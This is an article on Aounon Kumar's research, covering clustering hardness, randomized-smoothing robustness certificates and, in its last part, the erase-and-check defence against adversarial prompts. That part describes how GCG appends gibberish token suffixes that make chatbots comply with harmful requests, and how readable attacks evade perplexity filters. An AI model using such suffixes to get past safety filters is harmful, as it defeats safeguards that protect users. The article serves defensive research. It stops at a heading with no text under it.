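# Aounon Kumar: research on provable robustness and language model safety

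## Aounon Kumar's career, and what a robustness certificate is

Aounon Kumar is a machine learning researcher who studies robustness, which is how well a model's behaviour holds up when someone tampers with its inputs. Many of his papers concern robustness certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no attack of a stated kind can change a model's output or push its performance below a stated level. He wrote his doctorate on certificates at the University of Maryland. As a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, he applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. There he and his co-authors designed erase-and-check, a procedure that detects harmful prompts with a provable guarantee. He also co-authored a widely reported study of how to evade detectors of machine-written text.

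### From clustering theory to machine learning

Kumar did his undergraduate studies at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Mandi and his master's at IIT Delhi. He came to machine learning from theoretical computer science. On his homepage, he describes a master's thesis on how hard it is to approximate the best solution to a variant of the k-center problem. The k-center problem is to choose k of n places as centres (fire stations, say) so that the greatest distance from any place to its nearest centre is as small as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always finds the best choice. Theorists instead study how close to the best a fast algorithm can come, and for the standard problem the best guarantee is a distance at most twice the smallest possible.

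Kumar (2016), in *Capacitated k-Center Problem with Vertex Weights*, studied a version with two complications. Each centre can serve only a limited number of places, and each place has a weight that multiplies its distance, so important places need a nearer centre. For each complication alone, other researchers had already found fast algorithms that come within a constant factor of the best solution. Kumar proved that with both complications, for any ε > 0, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which few theorists believe.

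His proof starts from a puzzle known to be hard. Given a collection of three-element sets, one must choose some of them so that every element falls in exactly one chosen set. Kumar turns the puzzle into a map of places and distances. If the puzzle has a solution, some arrangement of centres on the map has cost w; if it has none, every arrangement costs at least w². A fast algorithm accurate to within a factor smaller than w could tell the two cases apart and so solve the puzzle, and the construction lets w grow almost as fast as n. Kumar also gave an algorithm that achieves a factor of n, which is close to the best possible. He showed that when all capacities are equal, a constant factor is achievable again if the algorithm may open 2k centres instead of k.

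A second theory paper, on fair clustering, appeared at the APPROX conference in 2019, with Ioana Bercea, Samir Khuller and four others as co-authors. Kumar explains in *Research Statement* that ordinary clustering algorithms can produce groups that favour one section of the population. The team studied algorithms with explicit constraints on who ends up in each cluster.

### Maryland and Harvard

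Kumar had two advisers at Maryland, Soheil Feizi and Tom Goldstein. According to the publication list on his Maryland page, his most frequent collaborator there was Alexander Levine, with whom he wrote five papers. These include a study of the limits of randomized smoothing (a method described below), certificates for a model's confidence scores, and certificates for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Feizi co-wrote all five papers, and Goldstein co-wrote four. Goldstein was also Kumar's only co-author on a method for models that output images or other structured objects instead of a label. Kumar, Goldstein and John Dickerson were part of a six-person team that certified object detectors.

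In February 2022 Kumar presented his thesis proposal, *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (Kumar, 2022), to Feizi, Goldstein and Dickerson. In it he proposed future work on gradual shifts in the data a model receives and on inputs that arrive as a time series. The finished dissertation, which has the same title, includes results on both. During his doctorate he also interned at Nokia Bell Labs and Amazon, where he worked on machine learning for network security and on uncertainty estimates for models that recognise human actions. His homepage gives his graduation date as 19 December 2023.

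By then he had joined Himabindu Lakkaraju, an assistant professor at Harvard with appointments in the Business School and the computer science department. Lakkaraju's CV, which has entries from 2025, lists him as a postdoctoral fellow from 2023 "to present". Kumar's homepage still listed the Harvard post in December 2025, though its latest news item is from August 2024. These are the most recent first-hand statements of his position, and they do not establish where he works at the end of 2026.

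Kumar's work at Harvard is almost all about language models. He worked on erase-and-check with Feizi from Maryland and with Chirag Agarwal and Suraj Srinivas, who were then postdoctoral researchers with Lakkaraju. Agarwal has since become an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, and Srinivas a research scientist at Bosch. Agarwal and Tessa Han joined Kumar and Lakkaraju on MedSafetyBench (2024), which evaluates the medical safety of language models. Kumar and Lakkaraju, working alone, studied how a seller might manipulate a language model into recommending a product. Vishisht Rao and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University worked with them on using a hidden watermark to catch peer reviews written by language models, and the journal PLOS ONE published the result in 2025.

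### Attacks, defences and certificates

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. In the classic case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for the eye to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. With a language model, the attacker alters a request to get past the model's safety measures.

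A proof about such attacks requires a threat model, the exact set of changes an attacker may make. For images this is usually a limit on the size of the change δ, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Kumar finds this limit easier to interpret because it bounds each pixel separately, for example at 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale of intensity. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that, with intensities running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by all 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can produce a far larger ℓ2 change, though no viewer would mind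 the difference, so a proof for small ℓ2 changes does not cover such rotations.

Researchers have built two kinds of defence. An empirical defence is one they have tested against known attacks. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, the most successful empirical defence was adversarial training, which generates adversarial inputs during training and adds them to the training data. The failure of one attack on such a model doesn't show that a stronger attack would fail, and stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences.

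A certified defence comes with a proof, called a certificate. For a classifier g, an input x and a radius r, the certificate establishes that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ of size at most r. Unlike a test, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Exact methods determine whether a successful attack within the radius exists. In 2019 they could not handle networks with many more than 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), which is a moderate size for image recognition. Conservative methods either prove the input safe or decline to answer, and they may decline even when the input is safe.

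Under this definition, a wrong answer can still have a certificate. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has a certificate with an infinite radius at every input, but it is useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model handles correctly and that a certificate covers at a given radius. No attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy on that test set below this figure.

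### Randomized smoothing

Large neural networks are too complicated for most direct methods of proof. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier around the unchanged network. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used tools from the theory of data privacy to prove the first guarantee for the method. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

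1. Take any classifier f, the base classifier, and choose a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of the input x, and add to every pixel of every copy an independent random amount from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ.
3. Run f on all the noisy copies and count the labels.
4. Return the most common label. This is the output of the smoothed classifier g.

In symbols, g(x) is the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is the Gaussian noise. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker moves the input to x + δ, the cloud shifts by δ, and when δ is small compared with σ the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A certificate follows because the label counts then cannot change much, however erratic f is.

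How far the attacker can move the input depends on how clear the vote was. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every change with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f gives the winning label on 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up on the other 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The radius rises to about 1.16 if the split is 99% to 1%, and shrinks to about 0.13 if it is 60% to 40%.

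The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The only known fact about f is that it gives label A to at least a share p_A of the cloud around x. The proof therefore considers the worst f that fits this fact, the one that loses the most votes for A when the cloud moves by δ. This f gives the other label to exactly those points whose likelihood rises most, relative to before, when the cloud moves. For Gaussian clouds, this relative likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and after the move it gives label A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. This reasoning follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to test between two hypotheses. In the 90% example, a change of size 0.4 brings the vote for A down to 68% at worst, and a change of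 0.64 brings it down to 50%. At 0.8 the vote could be as low as 38%, which would flip the label.

Because this worst f is a valid base classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A real network is unlikely to have this worst-case boundary, so g will often withstand changes larger than R, though the certificate does not guarantee it.

The method assumes nothing about f, so it works with networks of any size. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for image recognition. However, it requires a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so one estimates it from a finite sample and puts a cautious lower bound into the formula. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty, and the sample size limits the radius. With σ =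 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 1,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label support a radius of about 1.23, and 100,000 such copies raise it only to 1.91. Kumar counts the computation among the method's main practical faults and mentions millions of noisy samples for a single answer.

Noise also lowers accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show. For each radius, they report the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy, along with the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked images.

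| ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

At radius 0.5, the classifier labels 67% of the photographs correctly and has a certificate for 49%, so 18% are labeled correctly without proof. Larger radii require more noise, which hides more of the picture. At radius 3.0, only about one photograph in eight has a certified correct label, although random guessing among ImageNet's classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

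The formula for R does not include the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues point out that σ can grow with image resolution, because a high-resolution image can take more noise before its content disappears. This addresses the concern that a fixed radius means less as images get larger. They proved that Gaussian noise protects against ℓ2 changes, and that the vote alone cannot guarantee protection against any wider set of changes. They suspected that other noise distributions, as yet unknown, might do the same for other norms. A year later, Kumar's first doctoral paper tested this possibility for the ℓ∞ norm and found that the certificates shrink as images grow.

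## Doctoral work at Maryland: where certificates fail and how far they extend

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, ICML 2020) shows that ℓ∞ certificates weaken as images grow. With the noise that most smoothing methods use, the largest ℓ∞ change a certificate can cover shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. Kumar kept working with randomized smoothing but turned to what a proof can cover besides the class label of a single image.

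### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink

The theorem covers every ℓp norm with p above 2. The ℓp norm of a change δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). As p grows, the largest single change counts for more, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limiting case. Suppose the defender adds noise independently to each input value, always from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A and p_B again be the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up, with p_A at least one half. Then no certificate that depends only on these two shares can have an ℓp radius larger than

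σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

At p = 2 the exponent of d is zero. For the ℓ∞ norm it is 1/2, and the limit falls as 1/√d.

To prove this, Kumar and colleagues construct a base classifier that is easy to fool. It adds up all d values of the image and chooses a label based on whether the total is low or high. Random noise partly cancels in the sum, so its standard deviation there is only σ√d, and the boundary between the labels lies within a small multiple of σ√d of the clean image's total. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by raising every value by ε, which moves the total by εd, so an ε of roughly σ/√d is enough to flip the vote. Because this classifier is consistent with the observed vote shares, a certificate based on those shares alone has to hold for it too.

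Plain Gaussian noise already comes close to the limit. A change of ε in every value has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. When the vote splits 90% to 10%, that radius is 1.28σ/√d and the theorem's ceiling is 2.24σ/√d, so better noise could improve the certificate by a factor of 1.75 at most. The ceiling becomes looser as the vote nears unanimity, but the team proved a second bound for a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, and this bound stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius. Uniform noise does worse because its ℓ∞ radius falls as 1/d.

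In practice the loss is severe. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixel images with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 then guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255, or 2.3 steps on the usual intensity scale. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528 and the same ℓ2 radius guarantees only 0.33/255, a third of one step. Covering the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the larger image would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12, but Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on ImageNet had already dropped to 12% at a radius of 3.

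This limit might be avoidable because, as Cohen and colleagues had pointed out, larger images tolerate more noise. If σ could grow as √d without changing the vote, the ℓ∞ radius would stay constant. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. At a low noise level, the certified radii did grow with resolution because the base classifier became more accurate on noisy images. But people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that low resolution can't support. When the team compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same σ, the typical ℓ2 radius hardly rose, so the ℓ∞ radius fell almost as fast as 1/√d. They also found that the base classifier's accuracy depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape, so an unusual distribution is unlikely to win enough extra votes to make up the difference.

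Kumar later called the result a setback and wrote that the 1/√d decay holds regardless of the smoothing distribution. That claim is broader than the main results, which concern independent, identically distributed noise and certificates that use only the top two vote shares. A certificate that uses more information about the classifier could in principle be larger. Other researchers worked on the problem at about the same time, including Blum and colleagues, whose paper Kumar's team cites.

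The ICML paper ended by recommending noise tailored to each input. Pfrommer and colleagues (2023) report in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* that this approach has the same problem. They instead smooth in a low-dimensional space, which removes features that carry little information about the data but that an attacker can exploit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also moves the smoothing to lower dimensions and derives an ℓ2 certificate for the full-size input. Both methods avoid the 1/√d limit for some purposes, but it still holds for the kind of smoothing the theorem describes.

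### Confidence scores

Most classifiers output a score for each label, which users often read as the model's confidence. Ordinary smoothing discards these scores and counts only which label wins on each noisy copy of the image, so a 51% score for "cat" counts the same as a 99% score. An image can therefore have a large certified radius even if the winning label's score was low on every copy. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) average the scores instead of counting votes, and prove a limit on how far an attacker can lower the average.

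The simplest proof uses only the average score of the noisy copies. If that average is 0.55, the worst possible function scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, and an attacker can bring its average below one half with a change of only 0.13σ. But if every noisy copy scored exactly 0.55, the function would have to be constant, because Gaussian noise can reach any point, and no change could lower the average.

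To use this extra information, the team's method picks a series of thresholds, estimates what share of the copies scores above each one, applies the Gaussian bound to each share separately, and adds up the results. For instance, if half of the copies score 0.9 and half score 0.7, the average is 0.8. Leaving sampling error aside, the simple proof guarantees an average of only 0.63 after a change of size σ/2, while the method with thresholds guarantees 0.76. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it certified significantly larger radii than the simple proof. The improvement requires no extra noise, because the method uses scores that were already available.

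### Images, boxes and other structured outputs

Voting doesn't work when the output is an image, because two noisy copies of an input will almost never produce identical images. Some types of output can be averaged, but a few extreme outputs can distort the average. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires only a distance d(·,·) between outputs. It certifies that if the input changes by at most ε₁ in the ℓ2 norm, the output moves by at most ε₂ in the chosen distance.

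The procedure runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and looks for the smallest ball in the output space that contains at least half of the results. It returns the centre of that ball.

1. Find a radius R such that the ball of radius R around the original centre would still contain more than half of the outputs after any allowed attack.
2. After an attack, the smallest ball around the new centre also contains at least half of the outputs. Together the two balls hold more than 100%, so they must share a point.
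3. The new ball is no larger than R, because the ball from step 1 already contains enough outputs and the new one is the smallest that does.
4. By the triangle inequality, going from one centre to the other through the shared point covers a distance of at most 2R.

The Gaussian bound determines R. To guarantee that the ball still contains half the outputs after an attack, it must contain about 84% of the outputs on the clean input if ε₁ equals σ, and about 98% if ε₁ equals 2σ. Allowing for sampling error raises these percentages slightly.

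Finding the smallest ball is a version of the k-center problem from Kumar's master's thesis, with one centre and the option to ignore outliers. It is NP-complete for general distances, so Kumar and Goldstein use an approximation that returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The resulting ball is at most twice as large as the smallest one, which weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R.

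They tested the method on a face detector, which draws a box around each face. The distance between two boxes is one minus their overlap, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, the median certificate over 50 photographs guaranteed at least 80% overlap with the box for the clean photograph. Certificates for an image generator were weaker. The distance there was a measure of perceived similarity that satisfies the triangle inequality only approximately, which raised the factor from 3 to 10. The method also needs a lot of computation, by default using 10,000 noisy copies to produce an output and a million to certify it.

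### Rewards under an attacker who adapts

A reinforcement learning agent makes a long series of decisions, and an attacker who tampers with its observations can watch how it responds. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), presented at ICLR 2022, certifies the total reward the agent collects over an episode. The attacker may add a change ε_t to the observation at each step t, as long as √(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) is at most a budget B. The attacker can divide this budget unevenly across steps and choose each change after seeing everything that has happened so far.

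Earlier certificates for reinforcement learning covered each action separately, so they gave no useful guarantee for the total reward if even one action could change. That is a strict standard for a game like Pong, where the agent's move hardly matters while the ball is on the far side of the screen. Certifying the total reward allows unimportant actions to change.

Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over to a whole sequence of observations treated as one long input, because it compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one shifted by a fixed amount. In a two-step episode, the agent adds random noise to its first observation and then acts, and its action can reveal something about the noise. The attacker uses that information to choose how to change the second observation, so the size and direction of the shift at step two depend on the noise at step one. Different parts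 of the distribution then move by different amounts, and the result is no longer Gaussian.

Kumar and colleagues repair the argument with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, so they need to consider only deterministic attackers. Then they work backwards from the end of the episode. Once the past is fixed, the attacker's next change is a fixed shift of a Gaussian, and the worst-case damage depends on the size of the shift and not on its direction. They can therefore combine the budget for each later step with the budget for the step before it without changing the worst case. Repeating this leaves an attacker who uses all of B on a single coordinate of the first observation. That attack shifts the Gaussian by a fixed amount, so the familiar formula applies.

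The defence, policy smoothing, is simple. At every step the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to its observation and acts on the result. If the unattacked agent reaches a given total reward with probability p, then against any attacker with budget B it reaches that reward with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that wins 90% of its games would win at least 78% against an attacker with a budget of σ/2, and at least 61% against one with a budget of σ. The formula is the same as for a single image, so in the worst case the ability to adapt gives the attacker no advantage. The team constructed a one-step game that attains the bound, so no one can improve it without further assumptions about the game. To certify an average reward, they apply the bound at every reward level and add up the results, as with confidence scores.

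The agent needs only one noisy observation per step, so it runs as fast as before. The team does the heavy sampling beforehand, playing 10,000 episodes to estimate p with 95% confidence. They tested four environments: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill), and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. The Pong episodes ended after one goal, typically about 100 steps, and the Freeway episodes after 250. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' certified average reward against every possible attack was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under one actual attack. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, although the team couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

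The method failed on a full game of Pong, which runs until one side scores 21 goals. The formula assumes a worst case in which one disturbance can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, each round starts almost afresh, so an attacker has to keep disturbing the agent, and the attack budget needed to spoil the average round grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The defender's noise would have to grow at the same rate, but the agent can't tolerate more noise in a long game than in a short one. Kumar wrote in his research statement that the certificate works well even for long episodes, but the Pong result suggests that this holds only when the episode is a single contest. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later studied the same smoothed agents and replaced the level-by-level calculation with an optimisation method that bounds the average reward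 directly.

### Shifts in the data

The certificates described so far each protect one image or one episode against changes up to a fixed size. But changes in lighting or weather affect some images more than others, and a clever attacker would concentrate on the vulnerable ones. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) limit only the average change across the distribution of inputs. ICLR published the work in 2023 under a new title.

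They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one pairs the original inputs with the shifted ones in the way that makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible, and takes that average. If the distance is at most ε, the accuracy of a model that adds noise to its input changes by at most ψ(ε). For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distances,

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2σ)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. An average change of σ/2 can cost at most 20 percentage points of accuracy, so a model with 85% accuracy on the original data keeps at least 65%. An average change of σ can cost up to 38 points.

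The proof considers one pair of inputs at a time. The function ψ limits how much their noise clouds can differ at a given distance, and therefore how much the model's expected accuracy on them can differ. Averaging over all pairs gives the result because ψ flattens out as distance grows, so the bound allows at least as much damage when the budget is spread evenly as when it is concentrated. The model needs only one noisy copy of each input. Certifying its accuracy on the whole distribution takes about 25 seconds and 100,000 samples, roughly as many as earlier methods use for a single image.

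The distance need not count pixel changes. A shift in colour balance alters nearly every pixel, and its ℓ2 norm is far beyond any ordinary certificate, but three numbers describe it, one for each colour channel. Kumar and colleagues add the noise to these numbers and measure the distance there. In two cases on CIFAR-10 the guarantee doesn't weaken at all as the shift grows:

- **Hue.** The model rotates the hues of each image by a random angle drawn from the full circle. An image and its hue-shifted version then produce exactly the same cloud, and certified accuracy is 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.
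- **Colour balance.** The model keeps one randomly chosen colour channel, rescales it and blanks the other two. Scaling the channels up or down no longer makes a difference, and certified accuracy is 87.1%.

These figures are far higher than the certified accuracies for pixel changes in the previous section, but the problem is easier. The model discards the information that the shift would corrupt, which works only when someone can write the shift as a formula beforehand and the task doesn't depend on the discarded information. The team says its distances don't yet capture changes such as weather patterns and facial expressions.

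The theorem also applies to deliberate attacks, including those in which the attacker leaves well-protected images alone in order to change the others more. To protect privacy, some researchers have proposed making personal photographs "unlearnable" by adding small changes, so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary photographs. Because the changes are small, the altered and ordinary photographs are close in Wasserstein distance, so by the theorem a model trained and run with noise must have similar accuracy on both. Small changes therefore can't reliably protect the photographs, although in the experiments the noise also made the trained model considerably less accurate.

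The last certificate in this line is for data that arrive as a stream, such as speech or motion-sensor readings. Full-length Pong had shown that guarantees decay as a sequence gets longer. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) addresses this problem for models that use only the most recent w items. An attacker who changes the items by ε on average can lower such a model's average performance by at most wψ(ε), however long the stream runs. With a window of 10 items and an average change of 0.05σ, the loss is at most about 20 percentage points. Experiments on spoken keywords and human activities confirmed that shorter windows give stronger certificates, so a designer has to weigh robustness against memory.

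### The dissertation's account

*Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* presents these papers as a single effort to remove restrictions on provable defences. Kumar writes that earlier defences dealt mostly with classification and with attackers who act once. They also gave the attacker the same budget for every input and treated inputs as independent. He aimed to cover settings closer to real use, where an output may be an image, the attacker's budget may vary and an attack may unfold over time. All of these certificates use noise, but in his account each setting needed its own proof technique.

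## Erase-and-check: a certified defence against adversarial prompts

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that produces adversarial prompts automatically. It searches for a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, that leads a chatbot to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request. One string can work on many requests and several models. Suffixes of 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time, even against models such as GPT-3.5, whose internals the attackers could not inspect.

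Six weeks later, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. Feizi called the method the first provable defence against adversarial prompts, but acknowledged "some efficiency issues" (University of Maryland, *UMD and Harvard Researchers Develop Robust Defense Against Malicious AI Prompts*). The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper in 2024.

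### The case for a certificate

Kumar and colleagues argue that empirical defences each exploit a weakness of known attacks. For example, GCG's strings look random, so a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is, can catch them. But attackers adapt quickly. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* reports that Goldstein and colleagues posted a paper on 1 September 2023 in which they detected gibberish attacks with a perplexity filter. By 23 October, Sicheng Zhu, also at Maryland, and colleagues had posted an attack that uses readable text and passes such filters. Computer vision had already gone through this cycle several times. Success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that a defence needs a proof that covers every attack in a threat model.

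This conclusion depends on the threat model, because a new attack can defeat a certified defence too, by making a kind of change that the threat model leaves out. Zhu's attack does support the team's argument, because it defeats perplexity filters but still works by adding text, which erase-and-check covers if the addition is short enough. But users may overlook such conditions. Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people's expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

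Earlier certificates for text did not suit this problem because most limited the attacker to changes that a reader would hardly notice, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to hide the tampering, and the added string can be longer than the request. The team therefore limits only how many tokens the attacker adds and where, and allows the tokens to be anything.

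### The algorithm and its guarantee

In the simplest case, the attacker can add tokens only at the end of a prompt. The defender chooses a maximum number of deletions, d.

1. Run the safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. If the filter labels any of these d + 1 texts harmful, label the prompt harmful. Otherwise, label it safe.

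Suppose an attacker appends six tokens to a harmful request. Once erase-and-check deletes those tokens, the filter receives the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt, whatever the six tokens were. They may well fool the filter on the full prompt, but erase-and-check needs only one harmful label to flag it.

The team's Theorem 1 extends this to a whole collection of harmful requests. For any suffix α of at most d tokens,

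E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)].

The function is-harmful is the safety filter, both functions equal 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over the harmful requests P. In words, the detection rate under attack is at least the filter's detection rate on the same requests without an attack. The result also holds for a filter that sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, if probabilities replace the fixed labels.

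Certified accuracy can therefore be measured by running the filter on plain harmful requests and counting how many it catches, without generating any attacks. The figure is the same for every d, though a larger d makes the procedure slower and gives it more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

A filter that labels everything harmful would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the figure means little without the share of safe prompts that pass. The team measures that share by experiment but does not certify it, arguing that users have little reason to make a harmless request look harmful. This is reasonable when users write the whole prompt themselves, but an assistant that summarises emails or web pages also reads text from strangers, who could plant a harmful phrase to get the user's request blocked.

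### Why the team did not use smoothing

Most of Kumar's earlier certificates relied on randomized smoothing, and the paper's appendix compares erase-and-check with a version of it. That version checks the same shortened texts but labels a prompt harmful only if the filter labels a majority of them harmful. With d = 20 there are 21 texts, so at least 11 must be labelled harmful. If an attacker appends 11 tokens, 11 of the texts still contain some of the attack. The filter might label all of those safe, and the remaining 10 are too few for a majority.

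The vote can certify suffixes of length at most min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋), where s is the number of texts that the filter labels harmful when there is no attack. This number can be small, because a request often looks harmless once its last words are missing. The team calculated the limit for 50 harmful prompts and found that even if smoothing always reached it, its certified accuracy would be well below that of erase-and-check for suffixes of any meaningful length. An image classifier needs a vote because an attacker may want to change any label to any other, but here the only error that matters is labelling a harmful prompt safe, so erase-and-check can label a prompt harmful after a single detection.

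### Three places to add tokens

Kumar and colleagues define three threat models, which they call modes. The same proof works for all three if the procedure tries every deletion that could undo the attack. The table gives the number of texts to check for a 30-token input, counting the input itself.

| Mode | What the attacker may add | Maximum deletions d | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | One block at the end | 20 | 21 |
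| Insertion | One block anywhere | 20 | 411 |
| Infusion | Separate tokens anywhere | 6 | 768,212 |

In insertion mode, a one-token block can start in 30 places, a two-token block in 29, and so on down to 11 places for a 20-token block. This gives 410 shortened versions to check, plus the full input. Infusion mode requires deleting every possible set of up to six tokens.

For an input of n tokens, the number of checks grows in proportion to d in suffix mode, nd in insertion mode and n^d in infusion mode. For adversarial sequences of up to 20 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt would still need only 21 checks in suffix mode, though each would take longer, and about 19,800 in insertion mode. If the attacker may insert k separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (nd)^k. The team knew of no attack that scatters tokens as infusion mode allows, but included the mode to show that the method could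 handle new threats.

### Results with two filters

The team built two versions of the safety filter. The first was Llama 2, a general-purpose language model from Meta, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful" and to treat unclear or incomplete requests as not harmful. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller model, which the team trained on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts. They also included shortened versions of the safe prompts in the training data so that the filter would learn to treat these as safe.

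The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 520 requests that Zou and colleagues compiled. Llama 2 detected 92% of them, and DistilBERT detected all 120 in its test set. By the theorem, these detection rates are also the certified accuracies in every mode. For comparison, a 20-token suffix can lower GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

DistilBERT caught all 120 test prompts, but a filter with a true miss rate of about 2.5% could do the same. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, AdvBench, whose requests are short and state their purpose openly. A filter could do well on them and still miss a request that is worded less directly.

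The team asked ChatGPT to write 520 safe prompts on topics such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. In suffix mode, 97% passed with Llama 2 as the filter, and 98% of the 120 test prompts passed with DistilBERT. DistilBERT did equally well in insertion mode, even with up to 30 deletions, and took about 0.3 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. Llama 2 made more mistakes as the number of texts it had to check grew, and the team stopped at 12 deletions because both accuracy and speed had dropped.

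More checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a safe 30-token prompt. It would then block about 2% of such prompts in suffix mode, 34% in insertion mode and nearly all of them in infusion mode. But real errors are far from independent, and training on shortened prompts helps reduce them. In infusion mode with up to six deletions, DistilBERT blocked only one of the 120 safe prompts, although a typical one had thousands of versions.

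Running time is the bigger obstacle in infusion mode. DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for up to two scattered adversarial tokens, 4.6 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six. The safe prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. With up to six deletions, a prompt of that length has 6,476 versions to check, and a 30-token prompt has more than a hundred times as many.

### Faster variants without a proof

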